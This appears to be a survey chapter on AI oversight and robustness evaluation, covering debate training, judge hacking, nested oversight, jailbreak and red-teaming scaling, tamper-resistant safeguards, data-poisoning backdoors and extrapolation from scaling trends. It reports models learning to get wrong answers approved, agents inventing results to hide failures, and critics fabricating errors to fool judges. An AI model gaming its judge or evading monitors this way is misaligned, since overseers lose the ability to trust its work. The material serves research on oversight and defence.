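A judge that works well on fixed answers may fail once a model is trained against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the reward was the judge's verdict on each solution. As training continued, the reward rose, but accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to get wrong answers approved.

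In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which is 45% of the way from the baseline's 72.6% to the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of the run, so a developer without correct answers would not have needed to guess when to stop. Slower training may explain part of this stability, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic.

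An extra round, in which the model replied to the critic, helped only when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the model then learned to fool it sooner. The extra round slowed this down and raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a single critique.

The critics could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, critics often won by making things up. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

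The capability gap in this experiment was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model started slightly below that level. The result is good evidence that debate can protect a slightly weaker judge on mathematics, but we can infer little from it about a judge that could not solve any of the problems.

### What the theory of debate guarantees

Theorists have tried to prove that an honest debater can win however capable its opponent is. Each proof assumes limits on how much computation the debaters need or have. In the 2018 proposal, both sides play perfectly, which may require computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An honest AI system may be unable to do that much. For a problem of size n = 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

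In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, the honest side needs only polynomial computation for some problems, even if the dishonest side can do exponentially more. Polynomial means that the work grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. In the simplest form of the debate, one debater writes out every step of a procedure for answering the question, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the steps are correct, a dishonest opponent cannot find a real error however much computation it uses, and if they are not, an honest opponent can run the procedure and find the first wrong step.

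This guarantee requires a procedure that the honest side can carry out, with steps simple enough for the judge to check reliably. Many real arguments do not follow such a procedure, so debaters have to break a claim into smaller claims of their own choosing. A dishonest debater can exploit this freedom to hide an error, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a false conclusion might rest on 100 plausible steps, exactly one of which is wrong, with neither debater able to tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty step. Finding it could take an impractical amount of computation, even though building the argument was easy. If the honest debater challenges a sound step, the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

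Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to find the error. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator can rate every step as 99% likely. Together, these estimates imply that about one step is wrong, so they do not support the conclusion. If the prover cannot locate the error either, it has no clearly mistaken estimate to dispute.

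The same small doubts could discredit a correct argument that needs all 100 of its steps. The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that slight changes in the estimates for the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much.

| Version of debate | Computation the honest side needs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal (2018) | Possibly exponential | Both sides play perfectly |
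| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Polynomial, even against an exponentially stronger opponent | The honest side can carry out a procedure with checkable steps |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Similar to its opponent's | The conclusion is stable |

These proofs guarantee that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Elasky and colleagues note that a safety argument based on debate also needs assumptions about whether training converges and explores enough strategies. The experiments with critics that made up errors raise a further problem, because the proofs assume the judge is reliable on the small questions it has to decide.

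### Rating overseers and their opponents

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how the success of oversight changes with the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is a system from chess that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. For an overseer rated E_G and an opponent rated E_H,

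chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated equal to the system has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance is 9% if it is rated 400 points lower and 91% if it is rated 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one task. To connect them with general ability, g, Engels and colleagues used models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Their three-part curve for task skill, with a plateau at each end, has this formula:

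| General ability | Task rating |
|---|---|
| g ≤ g₁ | E₁ |
| g₁ < g < g₂ | E₁ + α(g − g₁) |
| g ≥ g₂ | E₂ |

Between the plateaus, each additional point of general ability adds α points of task skill. Results from a simple counting game had this three-part shape. For the four oversight games, Engels and colleagues used simpler curves where the data did not show both plateaus.

They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the final target is 400 general points above the first overseer. Their calculation allows intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer, and uses the number of steps that works best for each game.

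| Game | Overseer's task | Change in task skill as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Rises for judges, flat for debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a party game | Rises for both, faster for overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behavior in a program | Rises for both, faster for opponents | 10.0% |
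| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a simulated escape | Rises for overseers, mostly flat for opponents | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the results for the other games, but a judge who picks sides at random would win half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The figure is therefore no evidence that debate is a safer method, although it is encouraging that judges improved with general ability while debaters did not.

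The percentages are rough guides. The calculation assumes the fitted lines continue without reaching the upper plateau. The researchers told the models to act as opponents, and a model with its own harmful aim may behave differently. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect people's preferences for answer style.

### When intermediate steps help and then harm

Nested oversight makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose task skill rises one point for each point of general ability in both roles, and the final target is 400 general points above the first overseer but has the same task rating. An overseer then has a 400-point task-rating advantage over an opponent with the same general ability.

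With n steps, each overseer faces a model that is 400/n general points stronger. Its remaining advantage in the task is 400 − 400/n points. Putting this into the Elo formula and multiplying the chances for all n steps gives

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^(−(1 − 1/n)))]^n

| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
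| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 320 | 86.3% | 47.9% |
| 8 | 350 | 88.2% | 36.7% |

The second step helps because it gives each overseer a large advantage. Further steps increase the advantage only slightly, and each is another chance to fail. The advantage stays below 400 points however many steps there are, so no step has more than a 91% chance of success, and the overall chance of success eventually falls toward zero as steps are added. With five or more steps, nested oversight does worse than a single step.

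If overseers have no advantage over equally capable opponents, adding even a second step lowers the success rate. With the same slopes and a task gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently, but an undetected fault in one model could make it a worse overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence could make errors accumulate or shrink.

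Burns and colleagues trained a chain of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess puzzles, where large gaps between supervisor and student had caused the most trouble, this recovered much more of the performance gap than a single step. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the preference task. They tested only this number of steps, so the results don't show where adding more would start to do harm.

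### The gap or the judge's own quality

Improving the overseer also narrows the capability gap, so many experiments don't show whether the overseer's ability or the gap matters. The comparison of 1.5B and 7B teachers changed both, as did weakening the judge in the debate experiment. One way to separate them is to keep the same overseer and change only the model it supervises. Burns and colleagues did this with larger students, and the direction of the effect depended on the task.

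*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems, using a judge's verdict as the reward. It paired each model with different judges, and in most pairings the judge was at least as large as the model in training. "Gap" here therefore means the judge's lead over the model, and a larger gap should make the judge harder to hack.

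Wang measured how many training steps it took before the judge accepted many more wrong answers than at the start. The main threshold for "many more" was half of the largest possible increase.

| Model in training and judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Average steps to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 3B | 6.3 times | 26 |
| 1.5B and 7B | 4.9 times | 90 |
| 0.5B and 1.5B | 3.1 times | 19 |
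| 1.5B and 3B | 2.0 times | 37 |

Wang chose to compare the first two rows with each other and the last two with each other. If the capability gap determined how soon a judge failed, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was judging should have lasted at least as long. But the 3B judge had a larger lead than the 7B judge and failed 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the gap explanation, and in both the weaker judge failed sooner.

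Judges that were better at the start of training also tended to be fooled less by the end. Wang measured initial quality as the chance that a judge would rate a correct answer above a wrong one. Its correlation with the final level of fooling was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Larger judges did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families, since judges of 7B to 8B parameters ended anywhere from 37% to 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer.

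Twelve combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The combinations shared judges and models, and each had only two to four training runs. Neither the judge's quality nor the gap clearly correlated with how soon the judge failed. Only one judge was smaller than the model it was judging, and it solved about as many problems as that model, so the experiment barely tested a weaker overseer. Wang's results are a good reason to measure the judge's own accuracy as well as the gap, but they don't show that the gap is unimportant when a model is far stronger than its judge.

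### Moving part of the judgment to formal checks

A weak judge may do better if it answers only simple questions and leaves the logic to a program. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn a user's request into precise rules and to extract facts from the record of an AI agent's actions. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determined whether those facts satisfied the rules.

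In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booked from the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $450 on a flight that arrives on March 16 and $300 on a hotel from March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the plan because the hotel booking starts a day early. A language model that judges the whole record at once could easily overlook the date.

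When tested on detecting whether agents had invented results to hide a failure, a 7B-parameter judge using formal checks was over 90% accurate, even with 72B agents. Ordinary judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% with 7B agents to 62–71% with 72B agents. Over this range, the formal checks largely removed the effect of the capability gap.

The method worked less well on two other tests, which covered unsafe actions and complicated user requests. Even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, accuracy ranged from 64% to 84%. The "correct" verdicts in all three tests came from a majority vote of three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The scores therefore measure agreement with strong models, which may make the same mistakes.

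Most of the remaining errors came from the language model, either in turning the request into rules or in extracting the facts. The solver guarantees only that its verdict follows from the rules and facts it receives. If the language model had recorded the flight's arrival as March 15, the solver would have correctly proved from that input that the faulty plan met the rules.

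## Attacker and tester effort: robustness within a budget

Whether a model resists attack depends on how much effort attackers put in. A model is robust within an attack budget if attackers using no more than that budget succeed at or below a stated rate. A claim of robustness that specifies no budget is nearly always false, because even rare failures turn up after enough attempts.

Researchers most often measure attack budgets in attempts or computing power. For attacks that change the model, they count extra training steps or harmful documents planted in the training data. They could also count working time. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, report that one of them needed a morning to think of an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and an afternoon to carry it out. The attack cut the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 94% to 4%.

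There is no fixed way to convert between these units. A million automated attempts may cost less than a week of an expert's time, so a model can be robust within a budget that is large in one unit and small in another. Testers may also stop an attack too early. Few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised testers to double the number of steps in an attack and check that success does not rise, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

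### Attack compute and defense compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the effort of attackers and defenders in the same unit, computing power. They turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers that sorted text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. Automated attacks then added text to each input to make the classifier change its answer. The researchers counted only inputs that the classifier had originally got right, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

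Without any defense, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute, a much more regular effect than that of model size.

The defense was adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the current model, adds the attacked examples to the training data, trains on it and repeats. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same attack success rate. After this training, attack success still rose smoothly with attack compute.

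To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. If A is that amount and D is the compute spent on adversarial training, a straight line on their logarithmic plot corresponds to

A = cD^s

where c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. Suppose s is 0.5. A defender who spends four times as much then forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If the attacker also spends four times as much, the success rate rises above 2%. In the experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained when both sides increased their spending by the same factor.

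A defender can also switch to a larger model. Larger models had higher lines, meaning that attackers needed more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. In the example, using four times as much compute on a larger model might force the attacker to use six times as much, which would favor the defender. Howe and colleagues think that, if the trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could take more compute to attack than to defend.

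No tested model had reached that point. The measure of defense compute also leaves out the cost of pre-training a larger model. The defender did worse against unfamiliar attacks. Larger models kept most of their protection when the added text came near the end of the input instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when the text came at the start. The comparison covers one kind of defense and mostly simple classifiers, so the balance could be different for chatbots with several layers of protection.

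### Weak attackers and strong targets

An attacker's skill matters as well as its budget. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models, using one model in each pair to try to get harmful answers from the other. They first removed the attacking models' own refusals, so that a refusal to attack would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Each attacker used automated methods that imitate human testers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

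The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers' average success rate rose almost linearly with their exam scores. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, and rapidly once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecast:

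logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. Putting that figure into the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The forecast is sensitive to small differences between high exam scores, because it treats a rise from 95% to 98% as a larger gain in ability than a rise from 80% to 89.8%. It also assumes that today's automated attack methods represent what people will do. Human testers can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, and better attack methods would raise the predicted success rates.

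Suppose a company's testers succeed 30% of the time against one model and 2% against its successor. The success rates alone don't show whether the new model is safer or the testers have become too weak to find its faults.

In Panfilov and colleagues' study, many targets resisted weak attackers but not stronger ones, so the weak attackers' low success rate was poor evidence of general robustness. But four early Llama models resisted even attackers far more capable than themselves, which the researchers attribute to unusually strict safety training. The study can't show whether the most capable commercial models it tested were robust or the attackers were too weak, because every attacker had a lower exam score than those models.

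Resistance to weak attackers is still useful if a model's real attackers are equally weak. That can change when a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, because anyone can then use it as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems after such a release. General ability is also an imperfect guide to attacking skill. For example, the Go program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. A weak model trained specifically to attack could be much better at it than its exam score suggests.

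### Retraining open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it on harmful examples to remove its refusals. Developers have tried to prevent this by building in protections before release. But they have to choose the protection before the attacker decides how long to train.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its safeguard as the first to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. Qi and colleagues later retested this method and another. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing details such as the random seed, training schedule or data was enough to overturn the original conclusions, so the earlier results had depended on the exact attack as well as its length.

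O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without documents on biology that people could misuse, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, while earlier protections had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtering did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. Further training on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it did restore such knowledge in models protected by a later adjustment instead of filtering.

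O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Their attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Training material may be harder to obtain. The researchers used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, which had cost over $200,000 to create along with its related datasets and tests. They suggest that good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, but they do not know how much an attacker could save by using worse data.

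The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Another protection reduced this problem, but no combination of protections withstood an attack that both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt. Filtering seems to work for specialized facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

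Zloczower and colleagues studied six protections that are added after pre-training. They applied each one to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each protected model on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times over. They repeated this at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. They tested the model 21 times during each run so they could see whether the protection had stopped the attack or only delayed it.

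In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest training speed, the protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. Zloczower and colleagues explain that each protection is designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps. Longer training exceeds that limit.

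The count of 72 makes the protections look more uniformly weak than they were, because even the smallest increase, 0.022, counts as a failure. One protection kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though that model was already less capable than the unprotected version before the attack. In some other runs, harmfulness rose but general ability fell, which would make the model less useful to an attacker. With the same protection, Qwen3-8B ended with a harmfulness of 0.241, while its score on ordinary questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

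Each combination had only one run. Three passes through the data is also a limited budget, so the protection that held on Zephyr could fail with more training. These results can't be compared directly with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, because this experiment measured willingness to give harmful answers, while *Deep Ignorance* measured specialized knowledge.

### Poisoned data: a number or a percentage

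In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the data that someone else will use to train a model. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Whether larger models are more vulnerable depends on how researchers measure the attacker's effort.

Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Each set contained 25 to 100 poisoned examples (0.5% to 2%). On average, larger models learned more of the unwanted behavior. This trend was statistically clear for harmful answers and political bias. The trend was in the same direction for a backdoor that made models write insecure code, but it could have been due to chance.

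One of the eight model families, Gemma 2, probably had the opposite trend. Its larger models may have been unusually robust, or its smallest one unusually vulnerable.

An earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), also found larger models more vulnerable when the number of poisoned examples stayed at 100. A 3B model made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker intended as a 770M model. The effect leveled off between 3B and 11B, but only because the 3B model was already wrong almost every time, so the plateau does not show that size had stopped mattering.

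Bowen and colleagues always used 5,000 examples, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose and fell together. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed this practice by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger.

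The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, but 100 documents were not enough. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant in each model's data to match the percentage in the smallest model's data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
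| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

About the same number of planted documents was enough for an attack at every model size. That number was a smaller percentage of the larger models' data, so larger models look more vulnerable when researchers compare percentages. They look safer if researchers assume that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, because the attacker would then have to plant over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. The number of documents is the most useful of these measures for judging an attacker's effort, since an attacker has to create and place each document, however much other data the developer collects.

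Souly and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Bowen and colleagues. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned example, while the additional clean data slightly weakens the effect. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The two teams also taught models different behaviors at different stages of training, so the effect of model size may vary between attacks.

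The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor in models of up to 13B parameters, and more complicated behaviors may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed for an attack also affects how developers should judge a filter. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves 100, which was too few in these experiments, while one that removes 97% leaves 300, which would probably be enough. If the attacker plants 100,000, even the 99% filter leaves 1,000.

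## Inferring safety outside the tested range

Developers often have to judge a system under conditions they can't test. Their evidence may come from smaller models, fewer queries or weaker attackers than the system will meet in use. An inference from the tested range to a larger value usually rests on four premises:

1. The safety property held throughout the tested range.
2. Its trend there was smooth.
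3. The mechanism that produced the trend will keep operating.
4. No new mechanism will appear and change the result.

Even if all four are true, the inference needs a margin, because a gradual decline can still cross the threshold beyond the tested range.

The first premise is stronger than most experiments can support. They usually show that the property held at a few values, with one training run at each. If 20% of training runs at every size produced a model that fails, one run at each of five sizes would still give five passes 33% of the time. More runs and sizes can fill these gaps, at least where models take little compute to train. They can't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, one measure of whether models depend on their written reasoning partly tracked the models' accuracy.

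### When a jump comes from the scoring

A smooth trend is less reassuring if abilities can appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, simply extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it earns credit with probability p^10.

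| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the exact-match rate by about eight. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, and would then seem to lack the ability altogether.

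Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none on a multiple-choice question. They also created jumps in the measured performance of image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

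Some research suggests that certain sudden jumps in models' abilities remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. Performance still began to rise above chance only once the model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others.

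A jump can matter for safety even when it comes entirely from the scoring. Code that breaks into a computer may be useless until every line works, so the strict rule may be the right measure of danger. Testers who also track the smooth measure, per-token accuracy, can see that the exact-match rate is about to rise while it is still close to zero.

### Differences between training runs

A jump or reversal may also result from chance in training. Two runs with the same data and model size can differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. A number called the seed determines both the weights and the order.

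*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. But training only one model per size could show a sudden jump, if one model came from the failing group and the next larger one from the successful group. With other seeds, the trend looked smooth.

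The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No run succeeded with fewer, and some succeeded with exactly three, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger size. A tester with one run per size could therefore greatly overestimate the minimum size for an ability and, if the ability is harmful, wrongly judge smaller models to be safe.

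Luck in training can produce an apparent reversal too. In this invented example, failed runs score zero:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score of successful runs | Average score of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Large | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The overall average is U-shaped, although successful runs improve at every step. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in a counting task.

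The effect of seeds is harder to measure in large language models, because hardly anyone can afford to train one many times. Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated training by resetting the last layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retraining each model 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B versions split into a group that could not answer in the required format and a group that scored at or above chance. The 1.5B versions all scored around chance or better. This is consistent with the results on addition, but the 80 versions of each model shared most of their original training, so they probably varied less than independently trained models would.

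### Families that differ in more than size

Researchers often estimate the effect of size by comparing models in one developer's family. If the developer gave only the largest model extra safety training, that model would look safer for a reason unrelated to its size. Bai and colleagues faced a subtler version of this problem when they trained models of every size on feedback collected with 52B models.

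Training models of different sizes in the same way may still bias a comparison between them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how training loss falls with size in language models of 4 to 268 million parameters. The smaller models were much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations of settings brought a 4M model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134M model. With only 4 or 16 combinations per size, the researchers could not fit a reliable curve. With 256, the results from models of up to 34M predicted the loss at 268M accurately. A developer who tries the same few settings at every size will probably put the small models at a disadvantage and mistake some of the resulting difference for an effect of scale.

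Performance on particular tasks changes less predictably with scale than training loss does. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that offered a different number of answer choices. On the reading test BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in ability, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

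These tests measure ability, but safety evaluations also score behavior on particular tasks, so we have no reason to expect their results to be more regular. A trend that appears in several model families and survives small changes to the test is much better evidence than a clean curve from one family.

### Where fitted curves break

A real, smooth trend can still end just beyond the last measurement. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction or steepness. With one such change, or break, it is

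y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, x is the resource, and a is the level that y approaches as x grows. The constant b sets the height of the curve, d is the location of the break, and f is its width, with a smaller f giving a sharper break. On a log-log plot of y − a against x, the curve is nearly straight with slope −c₀ well before the break, and nearly straight with slope −(c₀ + c₁) well after it.

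Only the factor in square brackets describes the break, and before a sharp break it is almost exactly 1. With f = 0.1 and c₁ = 2, the factor, including its exponent, equals 0.9998 at half the resource level of the break and 0.25 at twice that level. A researcher with data only up to half the break's resource level would have to detect a deviation of 0.02% to foresee the factor's fourfold drop.

Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition with datasets of different sizes. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated a noise-free curve, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to 415 examples. They conclude that if another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, there is currently no way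 to predict what happens after it.

The formula works well once the data include the break. In comparisons with four simpler curves, it gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Unlike them, it can also describe curves that fall and then rise. But a formula with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit to past data is little help in predicting the next break.

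Extrapolation can also fail without any break in the trend, because small errors in a fitted curve grow with distance from the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to separate samples of 128 training runs. The curves were similar near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the lowest loss the models could ever reach.

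This uncertainty could change which of two designs seemed better. The researchers compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable scale. Placing them before each main computation worked better over the tested sizes. The fitted curves predicted that placing them afterward would work better at some larger size, but only if each curve could have its own lowest loss instead of sharing one. The researchers could not check this assumption with their data.

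*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a scaling law may summarize behavior without fully explaining what causes it. A fitted curve is good evidence that some regular process operated in the tested range, but the curve alone can't show whether that process will continue beyond that range.

### What small experiments have predicted

Some extrapolations across large differences in compute have worked. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large models similarly. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a 57M-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760M-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute to train.

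This held on some tests even when the small model's answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still reflected slight changes in the probability it assigned to the right answer. Smooth scores have the same advantage over exact match. The relationship was weaker for the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA, particularly with 40M models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest.

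A high correlation means that small models can help a developer choose between datasets, but not that the large model will meet a particular standard. Suppose three datasets give a small model failure rates of 8%, 4% and 2%, and a large model rates of 16%, 8% and 4%. The correlation is perfect, and the third dataset is the best for both models. But if the limit is 3%, the small model passes with that dataset and the large one fails. Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and questions, so their results don't show whether the correlation also holds for harmful behavior.

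Forecasts of rare failures have an advantage because they keep the model the same and change only the number of queries. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each query in a small sample would produce a harmful output, then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger sample. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

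Their method assumes a regular pattern among the riskiest queries. If p is the failure probability of the worst query among n, then −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. They estimated that factor from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. In the following invented example, the factor is one half:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability of the worst query |
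|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failure here, but the worst query out of 100,000 would fail one time in ten. Evaluators could detect this risk from the trend in the probabilities, even if the smaller test showed no failures.

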